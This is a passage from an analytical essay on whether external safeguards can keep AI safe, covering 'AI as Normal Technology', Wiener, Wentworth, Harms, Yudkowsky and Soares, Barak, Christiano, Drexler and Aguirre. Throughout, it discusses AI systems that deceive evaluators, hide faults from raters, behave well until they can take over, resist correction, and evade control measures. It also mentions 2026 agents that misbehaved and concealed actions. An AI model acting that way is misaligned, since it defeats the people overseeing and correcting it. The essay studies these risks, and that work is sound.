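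Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. A system with so little common sense would fail at errands long before anyone let it run a factory, so it could hardly go on to seize the world's resources. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that catching such failures early is a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology, not a lucky accident.

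The argument is a good answer to the error in the story. A system that takes instructions too literally does so in small tasks as well as large ones, and its mistakes in small tasks do little harm. The owners can see that the robot has stolen something, so they don't need to understand its motives.

It is less clear how much trust a good record justifies. By the rule of three, which is used in vaccine trials, an agent that completes 10,000 minor tasks without a serious violation could still commit one in as many as 3 of every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, it would commit about 300 violations in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, which is less likely if the agent is promoted to more important work.

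According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor coauthored a paper proposing that developers of AI agents measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails on the same recognizable kind of request, so its owner can give those requests to someone else. The other fails at random, so its owner has to check everything.

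Earned trust also depends on organizations demanding proof. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions such as hospitals, when the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. In 2025 the social media site X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse. The company briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Doctors had also begun to consult ChatGPT about patients without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

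One company's release of a rude chatbot does not show that a power company would be equally careless, and the slow, stepwise trials of self-driving cars fit the argument better. But Kapoor and Narayanan now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their AI. This is a serious concession because their argument about earned trust depends on how organizations behave, and AI developers are the first to use the most capable systems.

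### Defenses outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want most protections placed downstream of the AI model, where harm would occur. They begin with deliberate misuse. To trick an employee into revealing a password, an attacker might ask an AI to collect public information about the person and write a friendly, persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Training it to refuse such requests would block honest users or miss the attacker. Much more private data about users would help it distinguish the two, but giving it that data would violate the principle of least privilege and create something new to steal. Downstream defenses such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

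"AI as Normal Technology" credits alignment with reducing biased and harmful output and with slowing down casual attackers, but argues against relying on it. The paper argues that defenses against criminals would also work against an AI that acted against its developer's or user's intent. For example, a hospital with well-protected computers is harder to attack, whether the intruder is a person or a program.

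That last step is weaker than it looks. An email filter screens messages from outsiders and can miss a few without serious harm, but a company's own AI agent already has login credentials and assigned work. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its employees are secretly working for another country, and password rules don't solve that problem. The project's members value control as a way to gain time while AI is near human level, but they expect it to fail against systems well above that level.

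The comparison still leaves a use for downstream defenses. Intelligence agencies also limit what each employee can see, and a spy with little access does less damage. But an agency would not hire someone it believed to be a spy just because it limits access, so intentions still matter to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a version of this problem called *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use but turns harmful once it has enough power. Such a system would pass every stage of earned trust. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one." Developers already test for deception and have found some in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have the advantage because they can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception and put several layers of protection around the model.

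Narayanan and Kapoor propose that developers meet the sixth condition through effort, by building products that do not work against their own testing or correction. This is a reasonable research program, but calling it "engineering" does not settle whether it will succeed, which is an empirical question about particular models and tests.

### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense when astronomers, in early 2025, put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. It was either on course or not, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further observations settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this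 sense. When an analyst puts it at 10% over the next decade, the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not yet happened, and more observation will not remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare misalignment to a possible asteroid strike because the risk depends on assumptions about how future AI systems will work, and research can check those assumptions. They also distrust estimates of its probability. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe. They would rather spend money on reducing the uncertainty than restrict AI based on a guess.

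The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Its members argue that forecasts of nuclear war are also guesses. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16%, and a quarter were at or above 40%. Hidden facts, such as a government's secret plans, could settle much of that question too. Someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%.

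The AI Futures Project adds that even a sound distinction would be dangerous if people used it to put off action. It cites a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from March 3, 2020, which described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its exponential spread. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast, though they could not say what would stop the virus. According to the AI Futures Project, many people at the time treated a pandemic as too speculative to prepare for because it depended on assumptions nobody had yet proved.

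"Incoherent" is too strong. More telescope time did settle the question about the asteroid YR4, and no instrument could do the same for a war ten years away. But that is a difference of degree, and it does not determine how urgent a risk is. Urgency depends more on whether the answer will arrive while there is still time to act. Astronomers had seven years to track YR4. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so waiting a month for further study in March 2020 was extremely dangerous.

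The charge of excusing inaction is only partly fair. Members of the AI Futures Project acknowledge that the essay does not state the recommendation they infer from it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, all of which they call worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be. In 2020 the equivalent would have been building up testing and stockpiling masks. Their position would have delayed restrictive measures such as closing borders, which have to be taken early or not at all. But restrictions imposed over a false alarm also do harm, and the AI Futures Project admits that for every COVID there may be several scares like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

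### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) partly accepts the view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He praises the essay highly and finds that it fits the economy so far, with average growth and unemployment under 5% in May 2026. But he thinks AI may be abnormally dangerous, because models can develop harmful abilities that even their developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may need to take extraordinary steps, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

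Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later, in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. They correct a common misreading by explaining that their argument about misuse, unlike their economic argument, does not rely on slow diffusion. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, without reorganizing a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

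They call a government's action extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. A ban on releasing a capable model usually has at least the first two.

They object on practical grounds that such bans do not last. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. To keep a dangerous capability rare, a government would have to restrict more and more of what people publish. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for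 releasing it. The government later loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Resilience would mean helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that someone with dangerous instructions cannot get the materials. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person can match are a precedent. Anyone could download them, and they ended up helping defenders more than attackers, although the early years of internet worms were painful.

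The case against relying on bans is persuasive if the lead is only a matter of months. But even a few months may be enough to repair the most important systems, and the authors accept that limited delays for this purpose can help. The larger problem for their view is that resilience, whatever its advantages on paper, will not protect anyone if governments neglect it. It needs agencies that cooperate, legislators who provide money and thousands of institutions that follow through, and the authors themselves doubt that the United States government is good at any of this. A ban needs only the executive branch and a few companies.

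### The exception for a sudden break

Some people who share the view see no need for an exception. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the fear of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. Narayanan is more careful. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but does not expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work.

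This is a little weaker than what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. In their guide to the essay, they argued that their reasoning would apply even to self-improving AI, because many of the limits on a system's power are outside it. A better-designed model would still lack permission to move money or approve a drug. The two statements are compatible if these outside limits can withstand gradual self-improvement but might not withstand a sudden jump.

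The AI Futures Project expects a cycle of AI self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, but does not think this requires a sudden jump. Its growth curves are continuous but very steep. If the project is right, "discontinuity" is the wrong exception to the view that AI will remain a normal technology. Institutions could fall behind without any identifiable break if AI systems changed faster than people could test and correct them.

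Kapoor and Narayanan find some support for gradual change in the incidents of 2026. The misbehaving agents were widely publicized while they were still far from causing serious harm, they were bad at concealing what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that additional money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They write that known control methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take new methods. The incidents fit the third and fourth conditions, since people noticed the failures and survived them. But people can only publicize the agents they catch, so the clumsiness of those agents is weak evidence about any that concealed their actions well.

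## The view that advanced AI breaks the pattern

People who expect AI to break the pattern usually accept that external safeguards made bridges and vaccines safe. But those safeguards work only if people can notice a failure, survive it and change the product. Sufficiently capable AI, they argue, will make at least one of those steps impossible, leaving only the system's own intentions to protect people.

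### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had done serious harm. He began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

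Wiener thought a machine could escape human control through speed alone, even if it was no more intelligent than people. An off switch would not solve the problem, since people also need to know when to use it. He compared people in this situation to patients with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because their muscles work but send back no information about their position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory running at maximum output. A huge stock of unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

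Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it." *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this passage as an early statement of what AI researchers now call value alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values.

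Wiener also considered a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to use war games, and if the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win under those rules while destroying the country. Of the six conditions, the machine would not meet the ones requiring that tests resemble use and that failures be survivable.

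Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

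A machine can do harm without having a will. Wiener's bottle factory has none, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can also cause harm, because a programmer may not foresee everything that follows from an instruction. Samuel did have a good answer to the fear that machines would rebel, which Wiener sometimes expressed, as when he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters.

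Narayanan and Kapoor hold a position close to Samuel's when they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. But one part of Samuel's reply no longer fits the technology. Developers now train a large model on examples and rewards instead of writing the rules it follows, and then study it to find out what it has learned.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, partly because Wiener expected them to remain much simpler than brains. Samuel thought events had shown Wiener's later fears to be "largely unjustified." Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* likewise presents Wiener as a prophet whose predictions failed, and suggests that today's warnings may also prove wrong. That is a fair verdict on the computers of Samuel's lifetime, but people could switch those machines off, so decades of experience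 with them do not test Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot interrupt.

### How trial and error can fail

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes several ways besides speed that people can lose the ability to correct a product. "Iterative design" is his name for the trial and error at the core of the engineering loop.

Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if trial and error can fix the problems with AI, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should work mainly on the cases where it cannot. This is sensible advice for choosing a research project, but it does not show that those cases are likely. His readers already knew about two of them. AI might improve so suddenly that developers have to get the first very capable system right, or a system might behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth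 concentrates on failures that could happen without sudden improvement or deception.

The simplest case involves hidden problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors and pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults but stop the software from reporting others, and customers are no better off. Nobody has to plan this, because the bonus rewards anything that reduces the number of messages.

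Wentworth thinks AI companies do much the same when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This rewards answers that look good to the raters, so if they regularly overlook some kind of mistake, training does nothing to discourage it and may encourage it. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems harder to see, and notes that this can happen even with weak models.

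Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. After training, they can see only 8. If training fixed the other 72, 28 faults remain, including the 20 that raters could never see. If it fixed half of the 72 and disguised the rest, 64 faults remain, 56 of them invisible. Raters see 8 in both cases. To tell these cases apart, developers need information that isn't used in training, such as customer complaints or a separate audit. They can collect this information, so the problem is less hopeless than Wentworth suggests. But if they respond to each bad audit by training the model until it passes, the audit becomes part of the training, and they can no longer rely on it to tell whether faults were fixed or disguised.

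Wentworth considers the objection that large organizations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore depends on how powerful AI becomes, as well as on how well its faults are hidden.

Even a system that hides nothing can cause a disaster if people don't know what to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online. The model would have told him that the generator could easily become a bomb, but he never thought to ask, and soon anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home. Testing whether the generator worked would not have revealed this danger. Wentworth compares this to leaded gasoline, since a laboratory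 test of an engine could not show what decades of exhaust would do.

Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder to argue that people can't solve this problem just by asking an AI what questions they should be asking. The lord watches an enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could make some powder and test it, but he would be following a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

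A careful lord might test it by burning a pinch at arm's length. People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, and the example somewhat understates this. But a small trial would not reveal a danger that appears only at full scale or after many years. In those cases the lord needs an adviser who is trying to help him, which is why intentions matter in Wentworth's argument.

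The last problem is that trial and error doesn't work for some goals. Wentworth uses an example from Paul Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments on him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such test. Bob's satisfaction afterward doesn't show that the help worked, because a skilled persuader could produce the same satisfaction. Wentworth writes that people in most fields have a fairly good idea of what they want before they start, whereas working that out is a central part of the problem in alignment.

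This fails the first condition, a specified job. Schools and courts have the same problem, since they also pursue goals that nobody can measure well. They manage partly because many people with different views can challenge them and slowly change them.

### Iteration by degrees

In practice, iterative design works by degrees, though describing worlds where it "fails" suggests that it either works or doesn't. Removing RotaShield from use took about a year, while removing leaded gasoline took most of a century. The important factors are how much damage accumulates before people find and correct the fault, and whether they can recover.

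Developers can also learn from faults they create deliberately. A model might hide a fault by behaving well in public, so that ordinary use doesn't reveal it. Researchers can still train a small model with a known fault and see which methods detect it. It is hard to know whether these methods will also find faults that nobody planted.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, alignment researcher Max Harms (2025) asks what iterative design would need to succeed. He wants developers to aim for a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it and shut it down and helps them find its flaws. Wentworth is sure that ordinary training methods cannot produce one. Harms agrees that they probably would not, and he thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless, but he does not think anyone has shown that it is impossible.

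He imagines starting with Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*. Thousands of copies work together, at about the level of very gifted people. Yunna is roughly corrigible in situations like those in its training but might go badly wrong elsewhere. Its developers are extremely careful. They control how many copies run and how fast, read its reasoning in ordinary language, examine its internal workings, and set traps to see whether it will misbehave. Yunna takes instructions from one person of excellent character.

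Harms groups Wentworth's problems under three headings and gives each a rough chance of ruining the project: 25% for a jump in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility really is. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms offers the 11% tentatively, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the three failures are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if the same bad luck or carelessness tends to cause all three, or zero if each tends to happen when the others do not. The estimate also assumes a team far more cautious than most companies, so even 30% is not reassuring. It does support Harms's narrower point that a plan can be unlikely to work without being certain to fail.

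Harms expects Yunna to search its own mind for signs of scheming and report them. Wentworth replied that training acts only on what an AI produces, so it can reward text that looks like the result of such a search but cannot directly reward the search. Wentworth also says faking a search may be easier than doing one.

Harms answered with the example of a student who passes algebra tests. The student might be cheating or might have memorized a few tricks, but a teacher can take away the student's devices and set harder questions, and each test the student then passes is some evidence of understanding. Researchers can learn about motives in a similar way. For example, beavers build dams over loudspeakers that play the sound of running water, which suggests that they are trying to get rid of the noise. Harms admitted the weakness of the comparison, which is that a beaver does not know anyone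 is studying it.

Wentworth concludes that people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the evidence. This goes too far as general advice, since the CDC was right about the risk from RotaShield when it had only incomplete reports. But indirect evidence is much less trustworthy when it comes from a system that has learned to produce what its observers hope to see.

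### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that even good evidence from weaker systems would leave uncertainty about artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the current version of a case Yudkowsky has made for many years. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the problem as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without a catastrophe.

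Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and After, when it could do so if it tried. The *first critical try* is the first occasion on which people could not survive or undo a failure. It comes After, whereas every test that people can safely fail comes Before.

The difference matters because the AI's options change. Another part of the book's online material, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob. To find out whether Bob would make a good dictator of their country, people could first make him mock dictator of their town. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so even a tyrant would have a reason to behave. Ordering an army to intimidate parliament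 is a very different option, and Bob gets it only after the test.

Probability theory shows how little the trial might reveal. Suppose the townspeople start out thinking it equally likely that Bob is honest or dishonest, and that an honest Bob would behave well in 99% of months. Each month of good behavior multiplies the odds that he is honest by

(chance an honest Bob behaves well) / (chance a dishonest Bob behaves well)

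Suppose an honest Bob behaves well in 99% of months, and the initial probability that Bob is honest is 50%. If a dishonest Bob is patient and behaves well in 95% of months, ten clean months multiply the odds that he is honest by (0.99/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5, which raises the probability to only about 60%. If a dishonest Bob is careless and behaves well in only 60% of months, the odds rise about 150-fold and the probability passes 99%. The calculation treats the months as independent. If a dishonest Bob decided at the outset to behave well until he got the real job, the later months would add almost no evidence.

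Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or convince it in a simulation that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that nobody can fully test the theory until the AI can actually take over. The AI may also change as it becomes more capable, or design successors that work differently. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they could not reproduce, as with space probes. Those engineers could rely on well-tested physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists.

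Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the division into Before and After is too sharp. Capabilities have grown quickly but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He writes that there will be many Bobs, the first working as interns and later ones in more senior jobs. For the division to be that sharp, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects increasingly large, visible failures long before any AI could kill everyone. People might still ignore these failures, but they would have had many chances to respond.

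Barak in effect predicts that dishonest AI will resemble the careless Bob for a long time, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the dangerous systems to resemble the patient Bob. If models that misbehave nearly always do so clumsily, and continue to do so as they improve, Barak's view becomes more plausible.

Two replies in the discussion make Barak's case harder to defend. The first is that even gradual progress can lead from failures people can survive to failures they cannot, so people would still need to generalize from the first kind to the second. In the second, a commenter supposes that AIs above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they caught would also be unrepresentative,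 because they were bad at hiding.

Barak doubts that an AI would wait for a more capable successor to act, since it would have to care whether a different model takes over. The objection is weaker because it has to assume this loyalty between models. Another commenter points out that conditions can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument from the first critical try shows that people must generalize to a new situation, but not how likely they are to get it wrong.

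In a 2022 reply, written before the book appeared, Christiano separates two claims he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates. He accepts the first, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can learn nothing about it beforehand from experiments and failures. He argues that researchers can build and study small examples of alignment failures, set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and check whether they meet them, and work on open theoretical questions. He thinks the lack of a full test makes the scientific problem harder, but not enormously so.

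Christiano thinks the institutional problem becomes vastly harder. An engineer whose rocket keeps exploding has to fix it before anyone will buy a launch, while a company whose AI has a fault that will matter only After can sell the product without fixing the fault and build a more powerful one. Nothing forces the company to solve the problem or shows people which laboratory examples resemble the real danger. This correction is useful because it shifts attention from what researchers could learn to whether companies will wait for them to learn it. It also makes Christiano's view similar to that of the historians who credit laws and inspectors with making technology safe.

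The book's argument does not strictly depend on the claim that Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people can learn from earlier systems, but insist that applying the lessons will depend on an untested theory. The remaining disagreement is over how good that theory could become, which nobody has measured. Lawfare's review of the book found that its thesis rests on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barak and Christiano differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mostly on the third.

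### Spies and spam filters

The same disagreement affects the choice of safeguards. The AI Futures Project compares controlling AI to espionage, where the loyalty of an agency's own staff is central. The comparison draws on a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password and some caution about strange emails will stop everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop.

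The joke rests on several assumptions that ordinary computer security takes for granted, but an intelligence agency can't rely on any of them. A company knows which programs it can trust, and its own spam filter is not designed to harm it. Its attackers have fewer resources than a government and will not spend them all on one victim. They are also subject to the law, and even a hacker who avoids arrest cannot get rid of the police.

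These assumptions would not all fail at once. The first fails as soon as a company gives login credentials to an AI agent whose motives it cannot verify, even if the agent is no cleverer than an ordinary clerk. The assumptions about resources and the law fail only if AI becomes extremely capable. Between those points, a disloyal agent is more like a dishonest employee than like Mossad, and businesses have long controlled dishonest employees with audits, spending limits and second signatures. Even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a mediocre system of control helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better.

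### The argument for good intentions, step by step

Wiener, Wentworth, Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project emphasize different dangers, but their reasoning has a common structure:

1. A product without intentions can have beneficial impact as long as external safeguards catch its failures in time.
2. External safeguards can do this only while something close to the six conditions holds.
3. Enough generality, optimization power, autonomy or speed will break at least one of the conditions.
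4. Developers will build systems with enough of these features to do so, and nobody will repair the safeguards first.
5. Once the safeguards have failed, the system's own intentions are the only remaining protection against serious harm.
6. Such systems therefore need good intentions if their effects are to be reliably good.

The histories of bridges, vaccines and search engines support premise 1. Leaded gasoline and steamboat boilers support premise 2, although they also show that a broken condition can lead to slow, costly correction instead of a final disaster. Premise 3 combines several separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

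| Feature | Conditions at risk | Evidence that bears on premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A specified job; tests that resemble use | How well results on tested tasks predict behavior on others |
| Optimization power | Failures that people notice and trace | Whether high scores keep matching good results as optimization gets stronger |
| Autonomy | A product that does not work against its tests or its correction | Whether models recognize tests, and whether they evade or resist safeguards |
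| Speed | Survivable failures; correction faster than spread | How long people take to fix failures, compared with how fast AI changes and spreads |

Premise 4 is about people. It is less likely to be true if narrow or closely supervised AI can do most useful work, and more likely if competition leads companies to give up such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both premises 3 and 4 because they expect organizations to limit what AI can do and to build safeguards that work.

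*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI imitates it, so electricity is a poor guide to what will happen. It adds that the break could be slow, because slow adoption is evidence about institutions more than about the technology they are adopting. The point about speed is sound, but a difference in kind does not show which safeguard will fail or why. The longer argument is more useful because people can test its parts.

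The argument's conclusion holds only if developers build such systems without first repairing the safeguards. Otherwise, AI would not need good intentions even if premises 1, 2 and 3 were all true. Good intentions would also not be sufficient, since a well-meaning AI could still make mistakes or serve a bad operator.

Premise 5 also treats the safeguards as if they either hold or fail completely. It is more realistic to give them a chance of stopping an AI that tries to do serious harm. If *a* is the chance that a system makes such an attempt in a given year and *s* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, the yearly risk from deliberate harm is

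*a* × *s*

Suppose society tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 1,000, developers can accept a 10% chance that the system would make one. If the safeguards miss half of all attempts, that chance can be no higher than 1 in 5,000. So the need for good intentions grows as the safeguards weaken, and developers have to know more about a system's motives well before the safeguards become useless.

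The intentions an advanced AI needs may also be narrower than benevolence. Harms's corrigible AI would have to let people find and fix its faults, but it would not need a view about what is good for humanity. Letting people fix its faults is the sixth condition, and once that is met, the engineering loop could correct many of its other mistakes. Corrigibility would not be enough for the machine that worried Wiener, which acts so fast that the damage is done before anyone can tell it to stop.

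## The view that the pattern holds only for AI kept narrow or non-autonomous

The argument that advanced AI needs good intentions assumes that developers will build systems general, capable and autonomous enough to defeat external safeguards. Some researchers agree that such systems would be dangerous but point out that nobody has to build them. They think AI could keep doing good without good intentions, as bridges and vaccines do, if developers choose designs that suit the engineering loop. K. Eric Drexler would divide advanced AI into many limited services. Anthony Aguirre would rule out systems that combine high generality, capability and autonomy. Yoshua Bengio would build a system that makes predictions but has no goals.

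### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from what AI companies sold at the time, mostly services such as translation, speech recognition and search. Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, argues that such services could multiply until together they cover nearly every task, including developing new services. People could then draw on the abilities of a superintelligence, although no single system would have all of them or any overall goal. This differs from the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent that pursues a goal in the world.

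Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator would have to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry to translate texts about them. But its task would still be to turn one text into another, and each task would end when the translation was finished. Drexler thinks training would keep the translator on this task, since any computation it used for something else would make it less efficient.

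This design protects the first two of the six conditions. Each service has a specified job, and its developers can test it on the kind of work customers will give it. Development is a separate process, so a finished translator doesn't keep redesigning itself after the tests. Correction is also easier, because developers can collect reports from many users and replace one faulty service without changing the others.

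Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand some decisions to machines. A person is too slow to launch a defensive missile or trade shares in a fraction of a second. But Drexler expects leaders to keep control of strategy, where they have time to think, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them several excellent options.

### Developing a drug in two ways

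Drexler applies the idea to an example from Nate Soares. A superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments, since nothing in the goal rules these out. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, divided among scientists, project managers, doctors, patients and regulators, and that AI could help with every one without taking over the whole.

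Suppose a company uses bounded AI services to develop a drug for a lung disease. One system searches published studies and lists proteins that may drive the disease. Scientists choose a protein, and another system designs molecules that should block it. A separately developed service predicts which molecules are poisonous. Chemists make the others and test them in cells and then in animals. Another service drafts a plan for a clinical trial, which an ethics board and a regulator can reject.

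Alternatively, the company gives one agent a budget, an email account and access to automated laboratories, and tells it to find a treatment as fast as possible. The agent chooses the protein, designs the molecules, orders the experiments and interprets the results. It can change its plan at any point without asking anyone. Several checks disappear or weaken:

| Check | Separate services | One autonomous agent |
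|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers score each service on problems with known answers | Developers can try the agent on past projects, but it may take steps that nobody tested |
| Screening for poisons | A separate service screens the molecules | The agent judges molecules that it designed |
| Approval | A scientist reads each result before the next step | Nobody reads the results until the agent reports them |
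| Repair | Engineers replace the faulty service | Engineers retrain the agent, which may change how it does everything else |

Without separate screening, many more poisonous molecules can get through. Suppose the screening service misses 10% of them, and the chemists' tests also miss 10%. If the errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both checks. If one agent designs the molecules, screens them and decides which tests to run, it can repeat the same mistake at each stage, and up to 10% may get through.

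Some checks remain, since the law still requires clinical trials and patients can still refuse to take part. The company could also make the agent stop for approval after every step, but it would then be using the agent much like a set of services. Most of the safety in this example comes from how the company divides the work, and an agent and a set of services could run on the same software.

That safety slows the company down. If scientists take two days to review each of 50 steps, review adds 100 days to the project, a delay that a rival using an agent avoids. Bengio has called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible," according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos is one of the agents that companies have built under that pressure.

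### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would restrict only one kind of AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the danger is concentrated in systems that are high in all three, and that nobody should build one until its security can be guaranteed.

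Systems with one or two of the properties can remain tools. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable, but it does one thing and runs only when a scientist starts it. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject, but Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that today's systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something."

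The conditions that hold depend on which property the system lacks. A narrow system has a specified job, and people can test it on that job. If a system lacks autonomy, a person has to act on its output and may notice a mistake before it causes harm. A system of limited intelligence is less able to outwit its testers or cause a disaster that nobody survives.

Aguirre's rule is hard to apply because all three properties come in degrees, and because autonomy is often added after the model is built. A user can write a short program that asks a chatbot what to do next, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A limit of two properties therefore has to cover how people use a model as well as how developers build it.

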